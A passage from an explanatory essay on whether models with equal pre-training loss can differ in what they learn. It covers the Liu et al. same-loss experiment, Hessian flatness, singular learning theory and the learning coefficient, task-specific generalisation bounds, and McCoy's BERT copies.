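The second kind of experiment compares models with almost the same loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to fill in hidden tokens in artificial text. They generated the text themselves, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats for text from a random grammar.

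To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal vectors to identify grammatical categories that never appear in the text directly. One network had ordinary training, and another had an extra objective meant to worsen its results on such tasks without changing its loss. For comparison, they also tested a lookup table whose vectors are the true probabilities of the hidden tokens.

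| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Harmful extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two networks' losses are 0.008 and 0.010 nats above the minimum, so one network's excess loss is a quarter larger than the other's. But excess loss can't explain the results, because the lookup table has no excess loss and did worst.

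Two models that reach the lowest possible loss can differ only on inputs that never occur in training, or in how they respond to further training. Liu and colleagues measured differences in how models respond to further training. Their result matters to engineers who will fine-tune a model, but it doesn't show that models with equal loss behave differently when people use them without fine-tuning.

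### Is the flatter solution the better one?

Liu and colleagues found that flatness predicted the results better than loss. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is lower for a flatter minimum. On a third task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the network with the harmful objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among networks of different sizes with nearly the same loss, as size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. After the loss levelled off, the trace kept falling and accuracy kept improving.

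They also proved that SGD drifts towards flatter solutions. Text remains partly unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the gradients from small batches stay noisy at the minimum. The noise is strongest in the steepest directions, and over many small steps it moves the weights along the set of best solutions towards a lower trace.

Singular learning theory doesn't directly explain this result. The proof assumes that the best solutions form a smooth surface and that the loss rises quadratically in the same number of directions, M, from every point on it. The learning coefficient is then M/2 everywhere on the surface, so it can't distinguish one solution from another. An LLC estimate might still distinguish them when the ratio s is small, but only because it would then be measuring curvature.

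In one simple case, Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution also works on shifted data. The training text consists of bracket sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A one-layer transformer can predict the hidden bracket by counting both kinds of bracket, or by combining many random features that happen to fit. The new task is to calculate the difference between the two counts in arbitrary sequences, most of which could never occur in training. Refitting the flattest solution's output layer on n labelled examples makes it solve this task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n).

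Counting is the right rule for this task, but in Wang and Murfet's experiment a network that only counts misclassifies every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is incorrectly nested. A preference for flat or degenerate solutions helps on shifted data only if the rule people want is such a solution.

### Measuring on the task's own data

Since the average hides rare tasks, an obvious response is to apply the same tools to data from the task alone.

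A generalisation bound for a single task can count only the tokens that task supplies. The bound for LLaMA2-7B, stored at 2 bits per weight, uses 1.2 trillion tokens and has a penalty of about 0.06Δ, where Δ is the range of possible losses. If a task supplies one token in 100,000, its bound uses only 12 million. The penalty then grows by a factor of √100,000, to about 20Δ, and the bound guarantees nothing. For the penalty to fall below Δ, the model's code would have to shrink from 14 billion bits to less than 35 million.

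As with the average loss, testing on new data is more informative. If a model correctly solves 90% of 1,000 new addition problems, we can be 99% sure that its true success rate on such problems is above 85%.

The case for a task-specific learning coefficient is stronger. A refined LLC is computed for only some of the weights, on a chosen dataset, or both. Suppose the loss on addition problems has a curvature of 100 in some direction, and the loss on all other text is flat there. If addition supplies one token in 100,000, the average loss has a curvature of 0.001 in that direction. At s = 10, this direction adds 0.005 to the ordinary LLC estimate, which the sampling noise would hide, but it adds 0.50 to an estimate on addition problems alone.

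A refined LLC could therefore detect that a network has begun to use certain weights for addition, but many different changes could produce the same estimate. The network might have memorised the sums of all two-digit numbers, or it might have learned to carry digits. Either would make the loss on two-digit sums more sensitive to the weights and give a perfect score on a test of such sums, but only learning to carry would also work on longer numbers.

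In the study of Pythia-1B, measurements of the loss's curvature also could not identify the computation. To find out which attention heads and layers close brackets, researchers had to intervene on the network and observe how its predictions changed. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in the curvature of the loss on bracket data correlated with changes in how much each part mattered (median correlation 0.51), but much of this was a trend shared by the whole model.

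Choosing the data is also a problem when the question is about unfamiliar inputs. Someone must first suspect that sentences with swapped subjects and objects cause trouble before measuring anything on them. McCoy and colleagues could test for the shortcut because earlier research had described it.

Unlike the loss, the LLC on the training data can differ between two solutions that make the same predictions on all of those data, because it also depends on how the predictions change when the weights move. Comparing LLCs might therefore show that two training runs have learned different rules before anyone knows which inputs would reveal the difference.

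The 100 copies of BERT would make a good test, since McCoy and colleagues released the weights. A researcher could estimate the LLC of each copy using only MNLI examples, then check whether the estimates separate the copies that do well on the overlap examples from those that do badly. If the estimates did separate them, a measurement on familiar data would have detected a difference in behaviour on unfamiliar data. The researcher would still need other evidence to tell which group was right about the doctor and the lawyer.
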